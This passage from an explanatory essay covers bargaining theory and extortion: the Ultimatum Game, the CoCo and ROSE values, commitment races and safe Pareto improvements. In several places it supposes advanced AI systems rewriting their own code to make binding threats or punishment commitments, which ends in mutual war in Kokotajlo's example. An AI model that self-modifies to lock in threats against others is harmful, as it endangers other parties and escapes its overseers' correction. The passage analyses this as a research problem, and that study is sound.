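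The extorter also has to believe that the target will refuse when the random choice requires it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who tried to meet a similar requirement. The employee told the boss that the chance of staying in the job would be 100% after the highest performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The boss gave an average rating, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and so stayed. The boss did not see the roll, but the employee had offered to generate the number from a seed fixed in advance, using a cryptographic hash that would let the boss check the seed later without learning it beforehand. A target could use the same method to hide her choice from an extorter until he has acted, then prove that she didn't cheat.

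The rule's effect also depends on the number of offers. Suppose a Proposer can try again after a rejection, and the Responder applies the rule to each offer separately. He first demands $9, which she accepts just under 5/9 of the time, and offers $5 if she rejects it. He averages about $7.22 and she averages about $2.78. Her refusals no longer cost him enough to deter the $9 demand, because a rejection leads to a fair deal instead of leaving him with nothing.

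She can prevent this by rejecting every early offer and applying the rule only to his last one, or by refusing to deal with him again after a rejection. But either policy may lose her a good bargain if he comes back because he has learned something about what the deal is worth. She may not be able to tell whether he has learned something or is using a tactic.

These calculations don't determine what is fair, and Arbital doubts that anyone can derive that from first principles. Its figure of $5 comes from the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what they add to the total over every order in which the parties could join. When neither of two players can get anything without the other, each gets half. It is also unclear whether a Responder should revise her idea of fairness when others keep disagreeing with it. She may keep losing money to honest misunderstandings if she never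 does, but if she does, people can change her idea of fairness by persistently making low offers.

### The stone marked "Threat"

An extorter could try to get round the rule by appearing unable to respond to incentives. Suppose the target faces a stone with "Threat" written on it, which will harm her unless she gives in. Nothing she does will change the stone's behaviour, so it seems that she should give in, just as she would swerve to avoid a boulder on the road. But if she always gives in to stones, people who want something from her will make themselves as unresponsive as stones, or send her one. A company does something like this when it assigns complaints to employees who have no authority to change its terms.

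*ultimatum game* distinguishes objects by where they came from. If a Proposer meets a robot that rejects every offer below $9, and believes that someone designed it to do this, he should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%. Otherwise an agent able to rewrite its own code could turn itself into that robot and collect $9. But nobody should turn down a field's grain because the amount is "unfair", since the field did not become less fertile in order to get a better deal.

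The target may not know whether a danger is natural or the work of an extorter. Suppose a driver loses 10 by swerving to avoid a boulder and 100 by hitting it, and that she can't distinguish natural boulders from those an extorter has set rolling. Suppose also that extorters have the baron's payoffs, so they stop if she swerves only 90% of the time. Under that policy she loses 19 on average for each natural boulder, compared with 10 if she always swerves. If N boulders are natural and extorters would send another M if she always swerved, she loses 10(N + M) by always swerving and 19N under the calculated policy. The calculated policy is better only if M is more than 0.9N, which means extorters would send nearly as many boulders as occur naturally. Never swerving is better than always swerving only if M is more than 9N. Most roads meet neither condition, so a driver on them should always swerve.

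The calculation assumes that extorters know her policy and respond to it. If an extorter decides what to do without considering how she would react, refusing with the same probability leaves her worse off without deterring him.

### Is rejecting an unfair offer a threat?

The Responder gives up money to punish the Proposer, which looks rather like what an extorter does. In July 2026, a comment on the online question "Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?" linked to *Probabilistic Negotiation*.

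The answer is yes under the strategic baseline, which is what someone would do if the other side ignored them. Suppose the Proposer will offer $1 whatever the Responder's policy is. Rejecting the offer would cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so she would accept it. She commits to rejecting it only because she expects this to change what he offers. Rejecting with a calculated probability instead of with certainty makes the penalty milder, but every rejection still harms both of them.

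But the Proposer's low offer fails the same test. If he knew that she would reject anything below $5, he would not offer $1, because he would get nothing instead of $5. He makes the low offer only because he expects her to give in. As with the firefighters and the city, both sides count as making threats under the strategic baseline, so neither can use it to decide which demand to resist.

One difference between the Responder and the baron is whether they would leave the other side worse off than if the two had never met. If the Responder rejects the offer, the Proposer gets nothing, which is what he would have had anyway. The baron would leave the countess 100 worse off. Walking away from a deal is therefore different from inflicting harm. However, a Responder who holds out for $9 is also only walking away, so this distinction doesn't separate greedy demands from fair ones.

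In a passage of fiction quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky explains that the rule is meant to ensure that neither side expects to gain by distorting its estimate of what is fair, and that it "isn't about retaliation". The size of the penalty supports this reading. A Proposer who offers $1 averages $4.97, 3 cents less than he would get from a fair offer, so the rule cancels his gain and takes almost nothing more. The baron, by contrast, threatens the countess with a loss of 100 to get 10. The Proposer can also always secure his full $5 by making a fair offer, whereas the countess has no way to keep the 0 she would have had without the baron's threat.

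People in experiments seem to make a similar distinction. According to *ultimatum game*, they are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter prevented the Proposer from offering more. Rejecting the offer would still penalise an unequal result, but it could not have encouraged a better one.

These replies justify a Responder in holding out for $5 only if $5 is her fair share. If the Proposer sincerely believes that he deserves $6, he can accuse her of trying to take $1 from him by refusing, and she can say the same about his offer. The strategic baseline does not settle which of them is right, and the rule for calculating the probability takes each player's view of the fair split as given.

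## Dividing gains so that threats count for less

Bargaining theorists have proposed general formulas for dividing gains fairly. Each formula takes a description of the whole game and assigns each party a payoff. If both sides accept a formula, they have nothing left to haggle over. But one side may still be able to raise its share by finding new ways to hurt the other.

### Threats that set the disagreement point

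In Nash's 1950 theory, the disagreement point is given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. These commitments determine the disagreement point, and the 1950 formula then divides the gains. Game theorists call this bargaining with variable threats.

Suppose the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally. Let V be the greatest total they can achieve together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if they disagree. The product of their gains is largest when the first party gets

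x₁ = V/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each party therefore chooses threats that would make his own disagreement payoff exceed the other's by as much as possible. A threat that would cost him $1 and the other party $3 raises his share by $1, and he never has to carry it out. The power to impose a $4 loss worked the same way in the earlier example of dividing $10.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a simple formula for the result, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They split a two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to come out as far ahead of the other as possible. If U₁ and U₂ are the players' payoffs, then

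- the first player gets ½ max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ val(U₁ − U₂),
- the second player gets ½ max(U₁ + U₂) − ½ val(U₁ − U₂).

Here "max" is the greatest joint payoff, and "val" is the value of the zero-sum game, which is the lead that the first player can guarantee himself and the second player can stop him from exceeding.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they will buy 100. If both sellers choose the same place, they split the sales. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2.

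| (first seller, second seller) | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| First at beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The sellers earn the most together, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the zero-sum game, both choose the beach and the first seller finishes $50 behind. His CoCo value is half of $240 minus half of $50, or $120 − $25 = $95, and the second seller's is $145. The first seller goes to the airport, earns $40 and receives $55 from the second. Neither is threatening the other, because both would choose the beach anyway if they couldn't agree. The formula gives each seller half of the $90 they gain by cooperating.

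In the baron and countess's original table, the highest joint payoff is 0. The table below shows the baron's lead over the countess, first with the original payoffs and then with her loss from exposure increased by 200, whether or not she pays.

| Baron's payoff minus countess's | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals, original payoffs | 20 | 0 |
| He reveals, her loss 200 greater | 220 | 200 |
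| He stays silent, either version | 20 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, the countess can hold the extorter's lead to 0 by not paying, so the CoCo value is (0, 0) and he gets nothing. With the greater loss, he can guarantee a lead of 200 by revealing. The greatest joint payoff is still 0, so the CoCo value is (100, −100), and the countess has to pay him 100.

The only change is that exposure hurts her more. He would still lose 100 by revealing the affair, and would still stay silent if he expected her to ignore him, so his demand still counts as a threat under the strategic baseline. He got nothing in the original version only because exposure would have hurt them equally. If he loses c and she loses D from exposure, he gets (D − c)/2 whenever D is greater than c. The CoCo value therefore protects a target only from threats that would hurt the extorter at least as much as they hurt her.

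### The axiom that lets threats in

Kalai and Kalai defend the CoCo value with a set of axioms, conditions that they think a fair arbitrator's decisions should meet. For games in which both sides know all the payoffs, five axioms are enough to rule out every other formula:

1. The players achieve the greatest possible total.
2. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's share.
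3. Gaining an option never reduces a player's share.
4. A player who comes out ahead in every possible outcome gets at least as large a share as the other.
5. Adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing options changes nothing.

Anyone who wants a different formula has to give up one of these. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, gives up the third. Diffractor points out that under the CoCo value, someone who gains a free way to do $1,000 of damage to another person can demand $500 for not using it. This gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, even if nobody means to use them.

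Diffractor's explanation of how the third axiom leads to this also applies to the baron. Suppose he could do nothing except reveal the affair, and the countess had a button that would give him 100 and her −100. She would press it, because otherwise she would lose 300. Now suppose he can also stay silent. By the third axiom, this extra option can't reduce his share below 100. The button is then redundant, so removing it changes nothing, and he is still entitled to 100.

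The mistake is to treat a baron who could have stayed silent as if he had no more choice than a boulder rolling downhill. Diffractor also gives the example of Chicken. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can count on any sensible opponent to swerve. If he had a wheel, his opponent would demand that he swerve some of the time, so being able to swerve would leave him worse off.

Diffractor first proposes changing what happens if talks fail. Under the CoCo value, a player may choose a fallback that hurts him because he expects the other to make a deal to avoid it. Diffractor would instead use a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither can gain by disobeying. The players then split any gains over this fallback equally.

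With the countess's loss increased by 200, the baron stays silent and she keeps her money in the only correlated equilibrium, so he gets 0. If a newspaper will pay for the story, he reveals it in the only equilibrium, and splitting the gain from silence equally gives him 52.5 and her −52.5. On these two tables, the proposal treats threats and offers just as the strategic baseline does.

However, many games have more than one correlated equilibrium, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. It is also unclear how to extend the proposal to more than two players, because what a coalition can achieve depends on whether the remaining players work together.

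A commenter objected that an updateless agent could choose a policy of driving straight in Chicken if talks failed, because that policy would get it a better deal. Such an agent would not limit itself to fallbacks that were best responses at the time. The commenter suggested basing the fallback on what actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid.

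### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players, a coin toss decides who moves first, and each player's ROSE value is his average payoff over the two orders. In each order, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first mover chooses an action and assumes that the other player will respond in whatever way is best for himself.
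2. The first mover pays the other just enough to choose the response with the greatest joint payoff instead. The first mover keeps the rest, and chooses his action to make this remainder as large as possible.
3. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan of all. He guarantees the first mover the amount from step 2 and keeps everything else.

If the first hot-dog seller moves first, he chooses the beach, where the second seller would join him and earn $100. They would earn $180 together if the second went to the airport instead, so the first can pay him $20 to go there and keep $80 for himself. The second seller then proposes the $240 plan, guarantees the first his $80 and keeps $160. If the second seller moves first, he takes the beach and pays the first $10 to go to the airport. The second then keeps $190 and the first gets $50. Averaging the two orders gives the first seller $65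 and the second $175.

In symbols, let F₁ be the most the first player can keep at step 2 when he moves first, and let F₂ be the same for the second player. The first player's ROSE value is

½(V + F₁ − F₂),

and the second's is ½(V + F₂ − F₁). Players may also choose their actions at random, in which case the second mover sees the probabilities but not the result.

The formula is like the CoCo value, except that it compares how much each player could extract by paying the other, rather than how far ahead each could finish in a fight. When the countess's loss is 200 greater, the baron can extract nothing by revealing the affair. Their joint payoff would be −400 whether she paid or refused, and she could get −300 by refusing, which would leave him with −100. He does better by staying silent, so F₁ is 0. F₂ is also 0, and the ROSE value is (0, 0).

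Diffractor proved that, in general, everyone's ROSE value stays the same when every player is given buttons that destroy any amount of another player's payoff, up to some limit. Pressing a button doesn't lower the presser's own payoff, and players can combine the buttons with any other action. In the two-player case, a button that takes 200 from the countess lowers both the greatest joint payoff and what she could get for herself by 200. The difference between the two, which is what the baron can extract, therefore stays the same.

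The ROSE value is also connected to Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers. Suppose each hot-dog seller thinks the fair result is the one in which he moves first, and refuses often enough that his rival averages no more than the rival's payoff in that result. The first seller would then limit the second to $160, and the second would limit the first to $50. Starting from (50, 160) and splitting the remaining $30 equally gives (65, 175), the ROSE value.

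With more players, the calculation averages over every order in which they could move. Diffractor first tried treating coalitions as single players and using the Shapley value to divide the result, but this could give someone less than they could secure alone. In the post's example, a bomb in a shared house counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The earlier version assigns the bomb almost −1, which is less than it gets by exploding, so it explodes. The final version guarantees every player at least what they could secure alone.

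### Objections to ROSE

One reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gets nothing from either, so under ROSE the customer needs to pay him only a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way, then suggested agreeing on the price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the loaf can promise him $1.01. A customer with only a 50% chance of wanting it can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. He then covers his costs, but still makes only a cent on average.

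The low price follows from the theorem. Suppose the loaf is worth $6 to the customer. A baker who can throw it away is in the same position as one who has to hand it over but has a free button that destroys $6 of the customer's payoff. The button can't raise the baker's share, so neither can the option of throwing the loaf away. The formula therefore treats withholding a benefit like inflicting a harm, though many people would want a theory of extortion to distinguish the two.

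The table compares the three formulas, with the payoff of the baron, first seller or baker given first.

| Case | CoCo value | Equal split from a correlated equilibrium | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Countess's loss 200 greater | (100, −100) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Baron has a newspaper deal | (52.5, −52.5) | (52.5, −52.5) | (5, −5) |
| Hot-dog sellers | (95, 145) | (95, 145) | (65, 175) |
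| Baker with a $6 loaf | (3, 3) | From (3, 3) to (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

If the baron could sell the story to a newspaper for 5, he gets only 5, and the countess keeps the whole gain from his silence. ROSE protects her from threats, but it also leaves very little for a seller when the buyer contributes only money.

It would be hard to raise the baker's share without losing the protection against threats. Diffractor proved that, for games in which one player can only pay, ROSE is the only formula that meets five conditions: adding free buttons for destroying utility changes nothing, each player gets at least what they could secure alone, the players achieve the greatest possible total, duplicate options make no difference, and extra options never hurt the player who acts.

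The theorem covers only harm that falls on the target whatever she does, and Diffractor acknowledges that ROSE does not fully resist conditional threats. Suppose the baron gains the option to reveal the affair unless the countess pays him 10. If he moves first and chooses it, her best response is to pay, so he gets 10. If she moves first, he gets 0. His ROSE value is therefore 5, even though he would lose 100 by carrying out the threat. The cancellation fails because the threatened harm lowers what she can get by refusing but doesn't lower their joint payoff if she pays.

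Diffractor points out that such threats are worth only what the threatener gains from them, however much harm they would do. If exposure were even worse for the countess but the baron still demanded 10, his share would stay at 5. But greater harm lets him demand more. If exposure would leave her 300 worse off, he could threaten to reveal the affair unless she paid 200. By the same calculation, his ROSE value would then be 100, equal to his CoCo value.

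Another reader doubted that a formula should resist these threats. If someone would gain $10 from an act, the reader argued, it is reasonable to pay him $10 not to do it. This argument is a good defence of the baron with a newspaper deal, but not of one who would lose 100 by revealing. A third reader thought it was hard to tell conditional threats from conditional rewards, since "I will reveal unless you pay" and "I will keep quiet if you pay" can describe the same plan.

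ROSE can also give several answers in one game when the parties can't pay each other. In that case, Diffractor uses an imaginary currency. Its exchange rate is the rate at which the parties could trade one's utility for the other's near a given outcome, and the outcome is a solution if applying ROSE at that rate gives it again. Suppose two people can agree on outcomes worth (0, 10), (6, 9), (9, 6) or (10, 0), or on a lottery among them, and get (0, 0) if they don't agree. Nash's 1950 formula gives (7.5, 7.5), but ROSE has five solutions, which include (7.5, 7.5) and range from about (5, 9.2) to (9.2, 5).

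The two people would still have to bargain over which solution to use. Diffractor suggested settling this with further rounds of ROSE bargaining. Each round should leave less to argue about, but Diffractor had not proved this. One reader asked what would stop a player from using threats in those rounds to get the solution he preferred.

In a comment, Diffractor announced a new formula meant to resist conditional threats, then found that it was still vulnerable. In a further edit, Diffractor reported a different version that provably avoids the problem, but said that much work remained. Diffractor's later posts include a series on updateless decision theory, but no completed successor to ROSE seems to have appeared.

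### A reason to keep to the rule

Kalai and Kalai describe a procedure two people could use to implement the CoCo division voluntarily. Each tells an arbitrator whether they will take part and commits to an action in case either declines. If both take part, they carry out the best joint plan and make a side payment that depends on the actions they committed to. If either declines, both must perform those actions.

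Suppose the countess's loss is 200 greater, and the baron agrees to take part and commits to revealing the affair if she declines. She then loses 100 by taking part and 300 by declining, so she takes part. This is an equilibrium, but there is another in which both decline, the baron commits to silence, the countess commits to keeping her money, and each gets 0. Kalai and Kalai prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in this way, with both players declining arbitration. The countess prefers the equilibrium without arbitration, and the formula gives her no reason to accept the one with it.

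The procedure also needs someone to enforce it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's 1953 setting, but much less of one when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. The baron would have to be bound to reveal the affair if the countess refused to pay, even though revealing it would leave him 100 worse off. If she expected him to back down, she would have no reason to pay.

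ROSE assigns the countess a better share, but it doesn't specify what she should do if the baron ignores it. Suppose he commits to revealing the affair unless she pays 200. She can calculate that her share was 0 in the game without that commitment, but she now has to choose between losing 200 and losing 300. She could pay with a calculated probability, here just below one in three, but that would deter him only if he responded to her policy, and he could try to make her respond to his instead. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes the same symmetry, in which the target and the threatener each have to decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's.

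Diffractor leaves open whether ROSE, or something like it, follows from more basic assumptions about agents. Such a derivation might explain why a rational target would hold out for her share. Without one, the formulas describe how two parties could divide their gains if both already accepted the same rule. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that classic bargaining solutions require the parties to coordinate on one idea of a fair deal.

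## When both sides commit first

A target who refuses threats on principle doesn't let the extorter's plans change her policy, because if they could change it, he would have a reason to choose plans that make her pay. The extorter can reason the same way. If he drops his threat whenever he foresees a refusal, targets have a reason to become people who refuse. He may therefore decide to threaten them whatever he expects them to do.

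Suppose the baron is deciding whether to bind himself to reveal the affair unless the countess pays. She is deciding whether to bind herself never to pay, and neither can see what the other decides. He thinks there is a 5% chance that she will refuse, so the threat is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him, compared with 0 for leaving her alone. She thinks there is a 5% chance that he will threaten her whatever her policy is, and that otherwise he will threaten her only if he foresees payment. She therefore expects to lose 5 if she refuses and 10 if she pays. So they both bind themselves, and each loses 100.

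The payoffs favour neither side by much, since the thresholds calculated earlier are about 9% for the baron and 10% for the countess. Each can make the better choice given their beliefs and still get the worst result.

### The commitment races problem

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general pattern, a commitment race, in which each party gains by fixing its demand before it learns or considers the other's. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away his steering wheel wins, because the other then does better to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels at once, they crash.

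Kokotajlo expects such races among "consequentialists", which he defines narrowly as agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their situation maliciously. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. An agent like this wants to commit itself before others do, so that the others have to adapt to it.

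"Before" can refer to the order in which each agent learns about the other, sometimes by calculation alone, rather than to clock time. A consequentialist gives in to any commitment it has learned about by the time it chooses, so an agent can get ahead by committing before it thinks about its opponent. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so the race also pushes agents to become updateless early, before they have thought enough to choose a good policy.

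In his main example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war, although both meant only to protect themselves.

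The two definitions can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose two agents are dividing $12, but the second has no use for more than $6. They get nothing if they simply fail to agree. Nash's formula gives each of them $6. The most they could hope for is $12 and $6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them $8 and $4, two thirds of each maximum. If the first agent insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second on Nash, they demand $14 in total, which is more than the $12 available. If they held each other's views, they would demand only $10, and both demands could be met.

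Suppose also that each side can either insist on its own solution or accept the other's, and that if both insist, they fight and lose $20 each.

| (first agent, second agent) | Second accepts $4 | Second insists on $6 |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts $6 | (6, 4) | (6, 6) |
| First insists on $8 | (8, 4) | (−20, −20) |

This is a game of Chicken. The first agent expects to do better by insisting if it thinks the chance that the second will insist is below 1 in 14. For the second agent, the threshold is 1 in 13. If each thinks the other has a 5% chance of insisting, both insist and they fight.

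Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may have to choose their commitments before they are wise enough to choose well. Each has a reason to learn more first but gains an advantage by committing early, even though the group would do better if everyone waited. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

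Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. He thinks commitment races may be a big problem.

### Would sensible agents join the race?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment get into these races. Under his rule for the Ultimatum Game, a player gains nothing by committing to an unfair demand, however early. He had invented TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended similar doubt about any argument that the player who commits first must get $9 and leave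 the other $1.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) questions this analogy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it, but in Chicken and the Ultimatum Game they want different outcomes. Becoming more capable should help agents overcome natural obstacles, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, which may also be becoming more capable.

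DiGiovanni also asks when a policy of making fair demands, and refusing unfair ones with a calculated probability, would prevent conflict in general. One possibility is that almost all capable agents adopt it. They might if they all reasoned the same way and each treated its own choice as settling the others'. But two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence, which weakens the connection between their choices.

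The other possibility is that the opponent observes or predicts the policy and makes the best response to it. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident of that, given that the fair agent refuses to adapt its policy to its opponent's. An opponent who sees that the fair agent has committed to refusing high demands has a reason to make a lower one. But an opponent who has already committed to a high demand can argue that the fair agent should see this and give in.

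Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning was not consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. He was less confident that the AI systems people build would reason that way. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which are consequentialist in that sense. An AI might also start thinking about commitment races before it was sophisticated enough to avoid them.

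Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a decision theory, even informally. He also thought it plausible that everyone would try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or that the result would be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

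Yudkowsky then agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, and did not claim to have derived a solution. His rule for the Ultimatum Game therefore shows how one agent can make an unfair demand unprofitable, but not why two agents with incompatible commitments would avoid a fight.

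### Being exploited and being harmed

In reply to Dai, Kokotajlo suggested that there may be no simple algorithm, of the sort decision theorists look for, that does well among many agents who can learn about each other and modify themselves. He proposed starting with an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and adding a constraint against being exploited. The agent would use a classifier to judge whether an imagined situation would amount to being exploited, and would not take actions that the classifier rated too highly.

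If the countess's classifier used the strategic baseline, it would stop her from paying the baron in the original case but let her buy his silence when he has a newspaper deal. The constraint closely resembles the added instruction that Arbital hoped to do without, and has the same weakness. An extorter who can simulate the target could search for a demand that exploits her without triggering the classifier. Kokotajlo replied that the classifier could also reject any demand that seemed to come from such a search, so the target would be vulnerable only if she didn't know that the extorter could simulate her.

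He added that the agent could improve its classifier by moral reasoning, as long as it applied the current classifier to that reasoning. Otherwise an extorter might talk the agent into dropping its defences. The agent could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might have committed to until it had worked out good rules for bargaining, and it could learn from the ideas of fairness that different cultures have used to get along.

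DiGiovanni objected that the constraint protects an agent only if potential exploiters respond to it. They may instead reason that compromising to avoid conflict would weaken their bargaining power, and adopt their own constraint against giving way. A target who assumes that extorters will adapt to her makes the same kind of assumption that an extorter makes about his targets.

Kokotajlo answered by distinguishing exploitation from harm. Exploiting someone means benefiting at their expense. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent who never gives in to them. But some opponents may hurt such an agent even though they gain nothing. A countess who never pays gives the baron no profit, but if he has already committed to revealing the affair, she still loses 100.

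DiGiovanni accepted the distinction, but said it was almost trivially true that people who never give in to bullies cannot be exploited by them. The difficulty is avoiding exploitation without suffering too much harm. An extorter who carries out a threat that hurts him isn't necessarily foolish, because he may have committed himself to it when it looked profitable, as the baron did when he expected to gain 4.5.

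How much an agent loses by adopting the constraint therefore depends on how many opponents have already bound themselves. Kokotajlo acknowledged that an agent concerned only with consequences would adopt it only if it expected to meet few such opponents, although other agents might value fairness for its own sake. Still, more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, and unconditional threats are a losing strategy when most targets refuse. Kokotajlo also noted that real agents seldom start out as pure consequentialists and usually have some evolved or learned defences against exploitation. DiGiovanni thought that commitments to harm others regardless would probably be rare, since an agent would need to have unusually little to lose. Neither thought these considerations removed the problem.

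Dai was less optimistic, because people are bad at resisting threats. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, and AI systems that learn from people might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. This is good reason to think a society can limit extortion even if its members give in. But suppressing extortion this way requires a powerful third party, which the baron and the countess do not have.

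### Reading each other's code

If agents can inspect each other's code before acting, they can avoid some of these conflicts by making their commitments conditional. DiGiovanni points out that this does not require LDT or any other "acausal" theory, meaning one that lets an agent take account of non-causal connections between its choice and other events. A CDT agent can submit a conditional program such as CliqueBot or FairBot. The program reads its opponent's code, and what it reads causes its action.

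CDT still recommends defection to an agent that suddenly finds itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot make its choice conditional. But many real agents, especially advanced AI systems, may be able to do so. This weakens the claim that resisting extortion requires logical counterfactuals, except in cases like Retro Blackmail, where the extorter relies on a copy of the target's original code.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents who follow acausal theories will generally acquire more resources. He argues that if a policy is profitable because others can observe it, a CDT agent can adopt it too. If nobody could have observed the policy, following it may just leave the agent worse off. Agents succeed when their visible dispositions lead others to treat them well, not necessarily when they do what would have been good if others could have predicted it. A reader objected that CDT agents who adopt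 all these policies have in effect become LDT agents. DiGiovanni replied that the two still behave differently when a commitment comes too late to influence anyone.

But agents that can read each other's code still have to decide what terms to demand. The two agents dividing $12 could each write a program whose demand depends on the other's, but they would then have to decide which program should adapt to which. If the first agent's program demands $8 whenever the other will accept $4, it does better against a program that adapts than against one that insists on $6. Each agent therefore has a reason to make its own program ignore the other's demand.

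### Updateless agents and superintelligences

Updatelessness does not fully prevent commitment races, though some people expect it to. An updateless agent does not have to rush into a crude commitment, because it can later do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some errors, such as an agent insisting on one formula because it had never thought of another. But when two updateless agents bargain, each will ignore what it learns about the other's demand, since using that information would weaken its bargaining position. They are once more playing Chicken without seeing each other's move, and they may start with different beliefs about what the other will do.

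In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader suggested programs that first look for a joint plan both consider fair. If they found none, each would cap the other's payoff slightly below what it considered fair, to give the other a reason to move towards its view. Soto asked why the other agent would not respond with an even more elaborate strategy, such as punishing agents whose idea of fairness was too far from its own. That would lead back to the war in Kokotajlo's example.

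Soto also considers the argument that superintelligences would be clever enough to coordinate. He accepts that they will probably solve many tasks that look impossible to us, but does not think this has to be true of commitment races. DiGiovanni's observation that the difficulty comes from other agents supports him, since a cleverer agent may also face cleverer opponents. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks people usually argue for this with too much confidence.

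The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could easily resist influence from another agent's commitments by making its own before simulating that agent. The next day its author became less certain, and three days after that reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The author still thought the proposed solution might work, but now because it could stop a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster if both raced. The original advice would not have prevented the overlap, because two agents who commit without simulating each other may still make incompatible demands.

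Another way to reduce the danger is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then reconsider. But the delay could start a new race to decide first whether to withdraw, so the procedure would also have to control the order of those decisions.

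### Safe Pareto improvements

Two agents who can't agree on what is fair may still be able to make their disagreement less destructive through a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. There are usually several such improvements and each agent prefers a different one, so noticing that one exists is not enough. When a fight would be very damaging to both, each can truthfully say that both would do better if the other gave up everything than if they fought.

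A safe Pareto improvement, an idea developed by Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a change to how parties carry out their strategies that leaves no one worse off, whatever their original strategies turn out to be. The parties still choose what to demand. For example, the agents dividing $12 could agree to walk away instead of fighting if both insist. Each would then get 0 instead of −20, and every other result would stay the same.

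A procedure that Yudkowsky suggested and DiGiovanni discusses would recover more of the money. Each agent starts with the division it considers fair and then offers a series of others, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. Suppose each agent lowers the other's share by 10 cents for every dollar it gives up itself. The first agent's offers then include ($8, $4), ($7, $3.90) and ($6, $3.80), and the second's include ($6, $6), ($5.90, $5) and ($5.80, $4). The two series meet at about ($5.78, $3.78).

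They waste $2.44 this way, but avoid losing $20 each. The penalty also discourages exaggeration. If the first agent claimed that $9 was its fair share, it would end up with about $5.67, less than it gets by claiming $8. Neither agent has to persuade the other that its idea of fairness is correct.

But one of them may still refuse to use the procedure. Suppose the first agent insists on $8 and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the second will insist on $6. Without the procedure, it expects 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = $6.60. With the procedure and the same 5% chance, it expects $7.89. But the second agent now risks only $0.22 by insisting, since it gets $3.78 if they clash and $4 if it gives in. If it insists 90% of the time, the first agent expects only $6.00 and would have done better without the procedure.

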